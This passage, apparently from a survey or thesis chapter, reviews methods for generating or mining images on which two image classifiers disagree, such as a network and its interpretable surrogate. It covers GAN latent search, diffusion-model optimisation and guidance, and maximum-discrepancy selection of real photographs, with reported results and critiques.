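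Their next experiment bears more directly on disagreement. They searched for images near a classifier's decision boundary, where a small change to the image can change the predicted label. They then switched off random neurons in the classifier on each run, so each run used a slightly different network. Across 10,000 boundary images of digits, the predictions of these networks varied by 0.75 on their measure, compared with 0.14 for ordinary test images.

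Kang and colleagues then compared two networks directly, a network with nine hidden layers and a larger standard one called VGG-19. Both classified house numbers from street photographs. Call the networks A and B, and let c be the label that B gives to the starting image. The search discards any image to which A still gives c and, among the rest, minimises

(2 + A's probability for c − B's probability for c) × distance between the new code and the original code.

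The first factor is small when A no longer predicts c but B still does, and the second keeps the image close to the original. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from noisy copies of the original code, combines pairs, adds small random changes and keeps the codes with the lowest scores.

The rule does not require B to keep its label. Suppose A gives c a probability of 0.1 on two images, while B gives it 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The first factor is then 1.2 for the first image and 2 for the second. The second image still scores better whenever its code has moved less than 60% as far as the first image's code, although neither network still predicts c on it and both may agree on a new label. A tester who uses this score should check both networks' labels on every result.

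The evidence from this experiment is a few pictures with the two networks' labels, and Kang and colleagues call the results "far from conclusive". They suggest that a tester could look for patterns in a larger collection. For example, if many of the disagreements had grey backgrounds, one of the networks probably struggles with them. They did not count how often the search succeeded or compare it with a pixel search on the same pair of networks.

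### Breeding codes for disagreement

In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of latent search for disagreements between two models. They assume that the tester wants to compare two classifiers of similar accuracy and can see only their outputs, not their training data.

Their tool, also called DiffGAN, first trains a GAN on the test set that the two models share, plus copies of each image that have been rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, brightened, or darkened. An automatic tuning program picks the GAN's settings by comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 from this enlarged set. The same GAN can be used for every pair of models on the same task. On MNIST, training took between 371 and 607 seconds, depending on the number of images.

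The search begins with 100 random codes, each a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1. In every generation it combines pairs of codes and makes small random changes to some of the results. Two parents V₁ and V₂ produce two offspring, number by number:

0.5 × [(1 + β)V₁ + (1 − β)V₂] and 0.5 × [(1 − β)V₁ + (1 + β)V₂],

where β is random. If the parents hold 0.8 and −0.4 at some position and β is 0.5, the offspring hold 0.5 and −0.1. The GAN turns each code into an image, both models classify it, and the tool stores every image on which their labels differ. Because DiffGAN has two goals, it selects survivors with an algorithm called NSGA-II, which favours codes that no other code beats on both.

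One goal is divergence, scored as the distance between the two models' probability vectors, plus 1 if their top labels differ. Suppose the models give (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.55) on one image. The vectors are 0.346 apart and both models choose the fourth class, so the score is 0.346. On another image, the models give (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.15, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15). These vectors are 0.300 apart, but the top labels are the fourth class and the third, so the score is 1.300. Two vectors with the same top label are always less than 1 apart, so images with different top labels always score higher than images with matching ones.

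That ranking suits a tester who counts label disagreements, but it ranks near-ties highly. Two models that give (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) score 1.03, while a pair at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.40) scores 0.55, though the second pair's predictions differ far more. Golan and colleagues' score for controversial stimuli ranks confident disagreements above near-ties, so it would suit a tester who wants clear-cut cases.

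The divergence score needs no gradient, so a tester could use it with a decision tree as the surrogate. The tree's output is constant over large regions, but the source network's probabilities still vary with the latent code, so the distance between the two outputs can guide the search.

The other goal is diversity. DiffGAN clusters the disagreement inputs found so far, picks a representative of each cluster, and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest representative. Without this score, a search could spend an hour on variations of a single disagreement.

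After the search, two filters remove images that look wrong. One is the GAN's discriminator. The other measures each image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the most similar real image in the GAN's training set and discards the image if the similarity is below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose that threshold by labelling 1,000 generated images by hand. They acknowledge that it may remove some valid images, and those would be the ones least like anything in the test set.

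### What the search found

The experiment covered eight pairs of classifiers, four on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. The models in each pair differed in one respect, such as architecture or training data, and none was an interpretable surrogate of another. The comparison tool was DRfuzz, which edits real images and checks them with a GAN's discriminator. Aghababaeyan and colleagues changed it to keep every disagreement it found. Each tool ran three times for one, two and three hours on every pair. The table gives the average number of disagreement inputs after three hours, to the nearest hundred.

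| Pair of models differing in | Among 10,000 real test images | DRfuzz | DiffGAN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 82 | 4,600 | 10,500 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, training images | 95 | 4,800 | 7,100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, optimiser | 268 | 10,200 | 15,500 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, training settings | 112 | 3,600 | 13,400 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 1,993 | 63,700 | 198,800 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 618 | 19,800 | 165,000 | 8.3 |
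| CIFAR-10, optimiser | 959 | 33,400 | 213,800 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, training settings | 1,750 | 63,200 | 227,700 | 3.6 |

DiffGAN found more disagreements than DRfuzz on every pair, about four times as many on average. For digits, its lead shrank from between 2.2 and 4.8 times as many after one hour to between 1.5 and 3.7 times as many after three hours. This may be because the search runs short of disagreements that the GAN can produce, or because the clustering slows down as the collection grows.

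Much of the lead may come from the generator rather than the genetic search. A GAN makes a new image in milliseconds, and one of the CIFAR-10 pairs already disagreed on a fifth of all real test images, so random codes would probably have produced many disagreements as well. The experiment didn't test random codes, a gradient-based pixel search, or DFLARE, the tool from Tian and colleagues. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out DFLARE because it stops at the first disagreement for each seed and mostly repeated its results when they reran it from the same seeds. The experiment is evidence that latent search beats one particular way of editing images, but weaker evidence that it beats input-space search in general.

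An ablation on two CIFAR-10 pairs tested what each goal contributes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured variety by the volume the images span in another network's feature space.

| Search goal | First pair: disagreements | First pair: variety | Second pair: disagreements | Second pair: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | 109,146 | 739 | 90,811 | 893 |
| Diversity only | 14,538 | 2,656 | 11,746 | 2,652 |
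| Both | 80,700 | 2,397 | 62,596 | 2,396 |

Adding the diversity goal reduced the number of disagreements found by a quarter to a third but roughly tripled their variety. The divergence goal works, since a search that ignored it found far fewer disagreements. DiffGAN's images were more varied than DRfuzz's in every setting, though only slightly on some digit pairs.

Three evaluators judged samples from the two-hour runs without knowing which tool had made each image. For digits, they accepted between 80% and 91% of DiffGAN's images as valid and between 75% and 82% of DRfuzz's. The tools were nearly level on one digit pair, at 80% for DiffGAN and 79% for DRfuzz. On the two CIFAR-10 pairs they examined, the evaluators accepted 78% and 71% of DiffGAN's images, against 67% and 58% of DRfuzz's. So even after two filters, they rejected between 9% and 29% of the sampled disagreements from DiffGAN's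 latent search as invalid images.

These shares depend on who judges the images. For a later experiment, a labelling company sorted 1,200 digit images from each tool for each pair and marked only 3 to 34 of DiffGAN's as invalid, under 3%. Those images came from the one-hour runs, but the difference in running time hardly explains so large a gap. The three evaluators were told to reject blends of two digits, whereas a labeller who must choose a digit or "invalid" may pick the likelier digit.

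That later experiment tested whether a program could learn from the disagreements which of the two classifiers to trust. For each pair of digit classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained one random forest on DiffGAN's images and another on DRfuzz's, leaving out images on which both classifiers were wrong. The forests trained on DiffGAN's images chose the correct classifier 79% to 87% of the time, and those trained on DRfuzz's did so 70% to 78% of the time.

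Some of that accuracy is easy to get. In the first pair, the second classifier was the correct one on about 86% of DiffGAN's usable images and 63% of DRfuzz's. Always trusting it would score about 75% on an even mixture like the test set, compared with 87% for the better forest. The test set contained only generated images, so the experiment does not show that the forest would choose well on real digits.

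A tester could train a similar program to warn when a surrogate is likely to disagree with its source network. Both classifiers were wrong on between 9.5% and 13.7% of DiffGAN's valid disagreements. Those images would be as useful as the others for this purpose, because a surrogate should reproduce the source network's mistakes too.

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also applies genetic search to latent codes, using a conditional GAN to find varied images that fool a single classifier. It argues for evolutionary methods on the grounds that they cope with noisy scores and adapt to different generators.

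### Random faces and optimised faces

Random images from a generator can also separate two models, so a latent search should do better than random sampling. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared random and optimised images directly in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They built six networks with the same basic architecture and trained them for different purposes, such as identifying people, naming objects, or recovering the shape and lighting of a head from its picture. Some learned from photographs and others from synthetic faces. The output of interest was the dissimilarity of two faces, measured as the distance between a network's internal responses to them, rather than a label. They wanted to learn which network's output best matched people's judgements of faces.

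The search used two generators. The Basel Face Model is a three-dimensional model of the human head, with 199 numbers for shape and 199 for skin texture. It is neither a GAN nor a VAE, but a search can change these numbers as it would a latent code. StyleGAN3 is a GAN that makes photorealistic faces. For each generator, the search changed the codes of 144 faces together, following the gradient of a score for how well the whole set distinguished the six networks.

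The score uses a second copy of each network, trained the same way from a different random start. A set of faces scores well when a network's judgments match those of its own copy much better than those of the closest rival. Two networks therefore count as different only if they differ by more than retraining would cause. A tester could apply the same standard to a surrogate by checking whether it differs from its source network more than a retrained copy would. If the surrogate is meant to explain one particular network, smaller differences would still count as errors.

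The search needed restraints even inside the latent spaces. Without limits, it pushed the head model's latent values far from the average and produced caricatures, so Guo, Schütt and colleagues kept every value between −2 and 2. StyleGAN3 converts its random input code into a second code, called W. Searching W gave steadier results than searching the input code, but W has no simple boundary between faces and other images, so they added a penalty for images that a face detector did not recognise. They still removed sets with visible artifacts or unnatural faces, and kept 12 of the 36 sets they produced for each condition.

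They then asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different they looked. With random frontal faces from the head model, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other. With optimised faces, two of the networks trained on synthetic faces did clearly worse than the other four. When the heads faced different ways, the networks already differed somewhat on random faces, and optimisation widened the gap between the best and worst of those trained on synthetic faces from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale.

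StyleGAN3's faces are more varied, and random samples of them were enough to show that one network, trained to identify people in photographs, did better than all the others. The search therefore adds less when the generator's random samples are already varied. The best networks also depended on the generator. The network that recovered head shape and lighting was among the best on optimised faces from the head model, but on StyleGAN3's faces the best were networks trained on photographs to identify people or name objects. A tester who compares two surrogates with only one generator could pick the worse one for the images they care about.

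### Moving toward other classes

The newest tools try to cover more of the latent space around each real image. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off in how far to move a latent code. Small moves give images much like the original, which reveal few failures, and large moves give implausible images. They distinguish their tool, LATTE, from earlier latent methods such as Mimicry, which improves a code step by step, and CIT4DNN, which tries combinations of latent factors and checks whether two models disagree.

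LATTE encodes a real image and moves its code part of the way toward the codes of images from other classes, called anchors, by an amount that a single setting controls. For an image of a 4, one anchor might be a 9 and another a 1, so the new images explore several directions in which a classifier's label may change. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a kind of VAE that replaces each part of a code with the nearest entry in a learned list before decoding, which helps keep the new images close to those the decoder was trained to produce. LATTE can test one model by checking whether its label changes, or two models by checking whether their labels differ.

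LATTE makes each new image with a single move in latent space, and no score guides that move. This suits interpretable surrogates, whose outputs may change too abruptly to guide a search. Duan and colleagues designed LATTE's two-model check for neural networks, but a tester could apply it to a network and a decision tree without changing the method. However, LATTE spends part of its effort on images where the two models agree, and it does not use those results to choose the next image.

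## The case for searching through a diffusion model

The GANs and VAEs in these experiments each learned a narrow kind of image, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or faces. Comparing two classifiers of everyday photographs requires a generator that can draw dogs, bridges and kitchen tools alike. A single text-to-image diffusion model can draw all of these because it was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and a tester can use it without further training. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used Stable Diffusion unaltered to study classifiers of birds, cars, food and faces, as well as classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

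They also argue for searching rather than writing prompts. Classifiers often fail on kinds of image that nobody has collected or thought to describe. Several earlier tools fill in a prompt template from a list of properties, so they can find only failures that the list covers. A search over the diffusion model's inputs can find any failure that the model can generate. One small experiment supports this. A neuron in an ImageNet classifier responds to a particular kind of water, and its activation peaked at about 8 on the training images. Two images generated from a prompt for water gave activations of 0.02 and 2.12, while two optimised images gave 17.6 and 16.4.

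Researchers steer diffusion models toward such images by optimising the model's inputs, by nudging each denoising step, or by training a small add-on for each test image.

### Optimising the noise and the text

DiG-IN relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise. At step t, the network estimates the noise ε in the compressed image z_t, and the sampler computes

clean estimate = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) × ε) / √α_t

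z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} × clean estimate + √(1 − α_{t−1}) × ε.

Here α_t fixes how much of the image is present at step t, from almost none at the start to all of it at the end. Each step therefore guesses the finished image and then puts back slightly less noise than before. The network makes its noise estimate twice, once with the encoded prompt C and once with an encoded empty prompt, the null text ∅, and the sampler combines the two:

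ε = ε(C) + w × [ε(C) − ε(∅)].

The guidance scale w is 3 in DiG-IN's comparisons of classifiers. Normally the text encoding C and the null text ∅ stay the same at every step, but DiG-IN gives each of its 25 steps its own copy of both. The search can thus adjust the starting noise, 25 text encodings and 25 null texts, for a total of 51 arrays.

For two classifiers f and g and a class y, the objective is

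maximise p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x),

where x is the finished image and p_f(y|x) is the probability that f gives to class y. With the source network as f and its surrogate as g, the search looks for images that the source network assigns to y and the surrogate does not. This is the single-class difference, so near-ties score low. The objective works in one direction and for one class at a time, so a full test of a surrogate would need two searches per class.

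The search starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It generates the image, cuts 16 random crops from it, adds a little noise to each and gives them to both classifiers. It then backpropagates the average score through the classifiers, the decoder and all 25 denoising steps, and uses the gradient to update the 51 arrays. Fifteen rounds produce the final image.

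Averaging the gradient over crops helps keep the search from ending in an adversarial pattern. The gradient for a single image scatters over the whole picture, but the average over crops concentrates on the object. The diffusion model also helps because denoising tends to remove adversarial patterns, and other researchers use diffusion models for that purpose.

DiG-IN's settings suggest that it steers the image mostly through the text. Its optimiser, Adam, changes each number by roughly the step size in each round, and the step size is 0.025 for the text encodings and null texts but 0.00025 for the starting noise. Over fifteen rounds, a noise value that is typically around 1 in size moves by about 0.004 at most. DiG-IN therefore stays close to the picture that its random noise would have given and mainly changes the encoded meaning of the prompt.

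### Three pairs of classifiers

Augustin and colleagues first compared two small vision transformers, one with ordinary training and one made robust by adversarial training. They searched for images that maximised the robust model's confidence and minimised the ordinary model's. Across eight images of cabbages, koalas, brown bears and dugongs, the ordinary model's confidence ended between 0 and 0.06 and the robust model's between 0.66 and 0.92. The objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. The reverse search gave richer textures and altered the shapes. Robust models were already known to rely on shape more than texture, so this comparison mainly shows that the method can recover a known difference.

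Augustin and colleagues got more surprising results from their second pair, a CLIP classifier and ConvNeXt-B. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so it can classify images without training on the classes, by comparing each image with every class name. ConvNeXt-B is a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way. For two images per class, the table shows the probability each classifier gave the named class before and after the search, with CLIP's listed first.

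| Class name | What the optimised images showed | Before (CLIP / ConvNeXt-B) | After (CLIP / ConvNeXt-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00 / 0.51 and 1.00 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.01 and 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | 0.71 / 0.01 and 0.86 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 and 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | Spoons on a wooden table | 0.99 / 0.93 and 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.92 / 0.04 |
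| Space bar | The words "space bar" against outer space | 0.09 / 0.01 and 0.02 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 |

In each case CLIP accepts an image that matches part of the class name, or its separate words, without showing the object. A person could describe each failure in a short phrase, which is much harder for a controversial image made of static. The search was not always necessary, since the plain prompt for a steel arch bridge had already produced two images on which the models disagreed strongly.

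Augustin and colleagues then replaced ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer and found almost the same failures, though one of the eight searches failed, leaving CLIP's confidence at 0.26. The failures therefore come from CLIP rather than from its pairing with a particular network. When a surrogate and its source network disagree, the same substitution could show which of them is behaving unusually.

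They also checked the failures on real images by searching LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, for phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". For the bridge and the spoon, they found many real images that confirmed the failure. For waffles the evidence was mixed, because ConvNeXt-B also gave some real waffles a high probability of being a waffle iron. Few real images matched the space-bar case. The search tool ranks images by CLIP similarity, so it favours images that a CLIP classifier would also score highly, which makes the failures easier to confirm than they would be on randomly chosen photographs.

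The bridge case has stronger support. ImageNet has a separate class for viaducts, and CLIP labelled 7 of the 50 viaduct photographs (14%) in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. Augustin and colleagues also altered misclassified photographs until CLIP called them viaducts, and the changes suggested that CLIP was separating the two classes by the shape of the arch.

The third comparison was between ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer of similar size. When the search maximised ConvNeXt-B's confidence in "goblet", it produced empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B classified as goblets and the transformer as red wine. Both were wrong, since ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass. The opposite search, which maximised the transformer's confidence in "goblet", achieved little. The transformer ended at 0.99 and ConvNeXt-B at 0.81 on one image, and at 0.86 and 0.68 on the other.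 Either the diffusion model cannot easily produce images with this disagreement, or fifteen rounds were too few to find them.

Apart from the 14%, all these findings are images, each reported with two probabilities. Augustin and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 classes yield a disagreement or how often a search succeeds. Each pair also consists of two full classifiers, neither of which is an interpretable copy of the other. The experiments are good evidence that the method can find differences a person can name, but weak evidence about how common those differences are.

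### What a gradient costs

Following a gradient back through a sampler takes a lot of memory because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every layer at every step. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 50 steps would need close to a terabyte for the leading models of that time. DiG-IN avoids this with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Wallace and colleagues calculate that using checkpointing to keep memory constant as the number of steps grows multiplies the computation in the backward pass by the number of steps.

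Their own method, DOODL, uses a sampler that can run exactly in reverse. It keeps two copies of the noisy image, x and y, and updates each with the noise estimate from the other:

x′ = a × x + b × ε(y), then y′ = a × y + b × ε(x′).

It then blends the two copies in a way that simple algebra can undo. Given the blended copies x′ and y′, one can recover y and then x, so the backward pass rebuilds each intermediate image when needed and memory use stays constant. After every update, DOODL also rescales the noise to its original length to keep it similar to the noise the model saw in training.

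The earlier shortcut was to guess the finished image from a noisy one in a single step and take the gradient from that guess. Wallace and colleagues object that the guess often looks quite unlike the final image, especially early on, so the gradient points the wrong way. They compared this shortcut with DOODL by steering Stable Diffusion toward particular species of bird, breeds of dog and models of aircraft, using a specialist classifier for each category. They measured FID, the statistical distance between sets of generated and real images, where lower is better. DOODL reduced FID slightly, by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while the shortcut increased it by 6.1%, 0.3% and 13.7%.

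Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, found a much cheaper gradient. They write the finished image x₀ as the starting noise x_N minus the sum of all N corrections that the sampler makes:

x₀ = x_N − (1/N) × [u(x_N) + u(x_{N−1}) + … + u(x₁)].

When Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO) computes the gradient for x_N, it treats every correction except the first as a constant, so the backward pass goes through the network once instead of N times. This shortcut does not change the generated image, because the forward pass still runs every step. For inputs that the steps share, such as a prompt encoding, SDO picks one step at random in each round and backpropagates through that step alone.

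Dou and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient for x_N is at most λ²ρ/(1 − λ), where ρ is a limit on the size of the objective's own gradient and λ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a parallel version of the sampler converges. The error is at most about 1% of ρ if λ is 0.1, but can be half of ρ if λ is 0.5. Because parallel samplers converge within a few passes, Dou and colleagues infer that λ is small.

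The comparison measured the time to compute one gradient on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, for a diffusion model that works on compressed images. AdjointDPM, the other exact method compared, treats sampling as a differential equation and solves it backward.

| Method | Time per gradient | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| DOODL | 27.2 seconds | 18.6 GB |
| AdjointDPM | 17.1 seconds | 15.9 GB |
| SDO | 1.9 seconds | 10.3 GB |

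SDO cut the time by 89% and the memory by 35% compared with AdjointDPM. At these speeds, the fifteen gradients of a DiG-IN search would take nearly seven minutes with DOODL and about half a minute with SDO. SDO is still slower than a GAN. It would allow fewer than 400 searches in three hours, while DiffGAN, the genetic search over GAN codes, collected at least 7,100 disagreement inputs in that time, though its images were tiny. A diffusion model therefore suits a tester who wants to study a few detailed photographs, while a GAN is better for counting thousands of cases.

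The approximate gradient also worked better than the exact ones. Dou and colleagues generated 1,179 images that ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly. They then searched for small changes to the starting noise that would alter the label, moving no noise value by more than 0.1. SDO succeeded on 96.3% of the images, AdjointDPM on 52.5% and DOODL on 51.6%. They attribute the gap to gradients growing enormously as they pass back through many steps, which makes the search unstable. Smaller update steps might have helped the exact methods, so the result is stronger evidence that the approximation is good enough than that exact gradients are bad.

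The same experiment also weakens one argument for diffusion models, because it shows that searching through a denoiser does not guarantee a difference that a person can see and name. SDO's changes were barely visible, yet nearly all of them fooled the classifier. DiG-IN's results are probably readable in large part because it uses crops and adjustable text encodings. A tester who optimises only the starting noise, with a tight limit on how far it moves, may get realistic photographs on which the source network and the surrogate disagree for no visible reason.

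### Steering each denoising step

A search can avoid most of this computation by steering the sampler during a single run. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, took this approach to make digits that people read differently. They object that the controversial stimuli Golan and colleagues made from noise are often unrecognisable, so they instead use a small diffusion model that they trained on MNIST digits.

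After each denoising step, the sampler moves the unfinished image a little in the direction that reduces a loss. For two classifiers and two target digits, say 3 and 7, the loss is

L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' output probabilities, q₁ is a target that favours 3 and q₂ a target that favours 7. H is the cross-entropy, which is small when a classifier's output matches its target. If each target puts all its weight on one digit, the loss is −ln p₁(3) − ln p₂(7). Suppose the first classifier gives the 3 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives the 7 a probability of 0.8. The loss is then 0.33. If the first is 99% sure of the 3 but the second gives the 7 only 1%, the loss is 4.6. The sampler can't do well by satisfying one classifier and ignoring the other. DiG-IN's objective needs only a low probability from the second classifier and does not ask it to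 prefer anything else.

Wei and colleagues apply ordinary classifiers, trained on clean digits, to images that are still partly noise, the kind of mismatch that Wallace and colleagues warn about. To handle it, they kept a finished image only if each classifier gave its intended digit a probability above 0.9 and another network predicted that people would accept the image as a digit. That network was trained on 276 people's judgements of whether generated images were digits, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those judgements. A tester should keep such a final check when the surrogate is a simple model, since its outputs on half-denoised images may mean very little.

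The resulting collection, variMNIST, has 19,943 images. Half came from this controversial guidance, with about 1,000 images for each of the ten pairs among five classifiers. The other half came from uncertainty guidance, which steers a single classifier toward an even split between two digits. Wei and colleagues showed the images to 400 people and excluded 154 who did badly on ordinary digits. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers, about six per image.

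They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two target digits and each target got at least 10%. If the two targets reached 80% together but almost all of those answers went to one of them, they called it a bias. Close to 80% of the images were successes or biases, so people usually saw one or both target digits. The bar for success is low, because with six answers per image, a single vote for the less popular digit is 17%, which is above the 10% minimum.

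How often people split between the two target digits depended strongly on the pair. The share of splits was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Controversial guidance also produced more splits than uncertainty guidance. When two classifiers guided an image toward different digits, people chose the digit assigned to the best two classifiers nearly 60% of the time, but chose the digit assigned to logistic regression, the simplest model, only about 20% of the time. Logistic regression is the closest to an interpretable model in the experiment, although it was trained on the true labels and not on another network's outputs.

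These figures describe images that had passed the filter, so they don't measure how often guidance produces a disagreement. Some targets were harder than others. Many images passed for pairs such as 4 and 9, but far fewer did for 1 and 3 or 1 and 5.

In another experiment, disagreements between networks partly carried over to the people they modeled, although the networks were only rough copies of those people. Wei and colleagues tuned a separate network on each of 18 people's answers, used controversial guidance on pairs of these networks, and showed the new images to the two people concerned. The share of images on which the two chose different target digits was about 3 percentage points higher than in the general collection. When they did choose differently, each person was about 12 points more likely to choose the digit that the guidance had assigned to their own network.

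Wei and colleagues also applied the method to natural photographs in nine broad classes, such as birds, frogs and crabs. They guided one diffusion model to generate a CLIP encoding, the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent an image, and a second diffusion model turned that encoding into a picture. The pattern of human answers resembled the one for digits.

### Training an add-on for each image

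The third approach temporarily changes the diffusion model itself for each test. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, a tool that freezes the diffusion model and makes a trainable copy of some of its layers. The copy's output passes through connections whose weights start at zero and is then combined with the output of the frozen layers, so at first the copy has no effect and the model generates its normal image. HyNeA feeds the classifier's prediction for that image into the copy as a control signal. It then trains the copy to reduce the sum of two losses, one for the pixel distance from the first image and one for how far the classifier's output is from a chosen wrong class. Training stops when the classifier's label changes, and the next test starts with a fresh copy.

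HyNeA needs no examples of failures because it learns only from the classifier's response. Tools that add controls to a diffusion model normally train on pairs of images and control signals, so they can produce only the kinds of change that the pairs contain.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two tools that search without gradients. Mimicry mixes the latent codes of a GAN. GIFTbench, from Maryam and colleagues, mixes and perturbs the latent codes of a diffusion model. Each tool made 100 images for each of three ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the ranges across the three classifiers.

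| Tool | Label changed | New label outside the original top two | Seconds per image | Classifier evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 0% | 64–98 | 17–25 |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 12–52% | 109–121 | 2,485–2,529 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 75–84% | 190–213 | 282–700 |

HyNeA needed far fewer evaluations, but each one includes a backward pass through the whole sampler, so the time saving is much smaller. The time per image also varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. At very low learning rates some images took up to 20 minutes, and at high rates the images became visibly distorted.

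The tools use different generators, which makes it hard to credit the result to HyNeA's method of steering. The test on a street-scene object detector is a fairer comparison because HyNeA and GIFTbench used the same diffusion model. HyNeA changed the label of every detection it examined, using 6 evaluations per image, while GIFTbench changed 72% and used 232 evaluations per image. Gradients therefore seem to help, at least against a single model that supplies them. On photographs of faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds and Mimicry took 52, but HyNeA changed the target attribute in every case and Mimicry in only 1%.

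Weissl and colleagues also asked people to judge the ImageNet pictures and received 20 valid responses. On average, 79% of judgements were that HyNeA's image still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, HyNeA's images scored 0.75, GIFTbench's 0.44 and Mimicry's 0.39. The sample is small. The judges saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and only four from GIFTbench, and they agreed with one another only fairly well. Still, the differences are large, and the gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is the most direct evidence here that a diffusion model can beat a GAN on complex photographs, although the two tools also search differently.

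HyNeA tests one model at a time. To look for disagreements, a tester could keep its pixel-distance loss and replace its other loss with the two-part loss used to generate variMNIST, so that the source network's prediction moves toward one class and the surrogate's toward another. Weissl and colleagues did not try this. They wanted each image to keep its original class, but label preservation matters less than realism in a fidelity test.

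DiG-IN, controversial guidance and a two-model HyNeA all follow gradients, so they would work with a surrogate that is a neural network, such as a sparse replacement for some of the source network's layers, but not with an ordinary decision tree. A search like GIFTbench's needs only outputs, so it would work with a tree, at around three minutes per image if the timings for ImageNet classifiers carry over. Evaluating the tree would add almost no time, since generating the image takes most of the time. A tester could also follow only the source network's gradient, lowering its confidence in the current label step by step, and compare the two models' labels after every step. This would find images where the network changes its answer and the tree does not, but it would not seek out images where the tree changes its answer while the network's output stays about the same.

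## The case for taking disagreements from real images

People who count only realistic disagreements can search for them in a large collection of existing images instead of using a generator. This takes little human effort because, as Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, disagreements between two models can be found without labels, by running both on the data.

If a collection of real images is a fair sample of those the models will receive in use, the share on which a surrogate and its source network disagree also estimates how often the surrogate will be wrong about the source. The number of disagreements that a latent search finds depends on the generator and the running time, so it is a poor measure of how common they are.

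### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, wanted to compare image classifiers on far more photographs than people could label. In their maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, every classifier labels a large unlabelled collection. For each pair of classifiers, people check only the k images on which the two labels are furthest apart. The human effort depends on k and the number of classifiers, so enlarging the collection adds only computing time.

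The distance between two labels comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific, with "dog" below "canine". It is the sum of the weights on the shortest path between the labels:

d(f(x), s(x)) = Σ w(e), summed over every link e on the path, with w(e) proportional to 2^(−l),

where l is the depth of the link's upper end. Links near the top of the hierarchy weigh most, so labels that share only a very general category are far apart. "Drake" and "American coot", both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while "fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart. A plain count of differing labels would treat the two cases alike.

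Wang and colleagues also required both classifiers to be at least 80% confident in their labels, which removes near-ties and many pictures of things that neither classifier was trained to recognize. To keep each set varied, they allowed at most three images with the same predicted label.

The collection held 168,000 Flickr photographs covering 200 of the ImageNet classes. It included only pictures uploaded after 2013, to keep it separate from ImageNet. Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs, and with 30 images per pair, five graduate students had 1,650 images to judge. For each image, they answered whether it contained the object the first classifier named and whether it contained the object the second one named.

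Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the images, both were right on 32.9%, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both can be right because a photograph can show two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. Wang and colleagues then computed the ratio of the two accuracies for each pair of classifiers and combined the ratios into one ranking. Its rank correlation with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy was 0.89.

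That agreement shows that 1,650 well-chosen images can nearly reproduce a ranking based on 50,000 labelled ones. The two rankings still differ in places. VGG16BN and ResNet34, two older networks, score 73.36% and 73.31% on ImageNet. The competition put VGG16BN above both ResNet34 and ResNet101, which scores 77.37%. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that VGG16BN copes better with hard photographs, but they had no third measure to check which ranking was right.

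The real images also show mistakes that a person can identify at a glance, as the best results from diffusion models do. For example, some classifiers confidently labeled toasted bread as a toaster, or an underwater scene without a snorkel as a snorkel.

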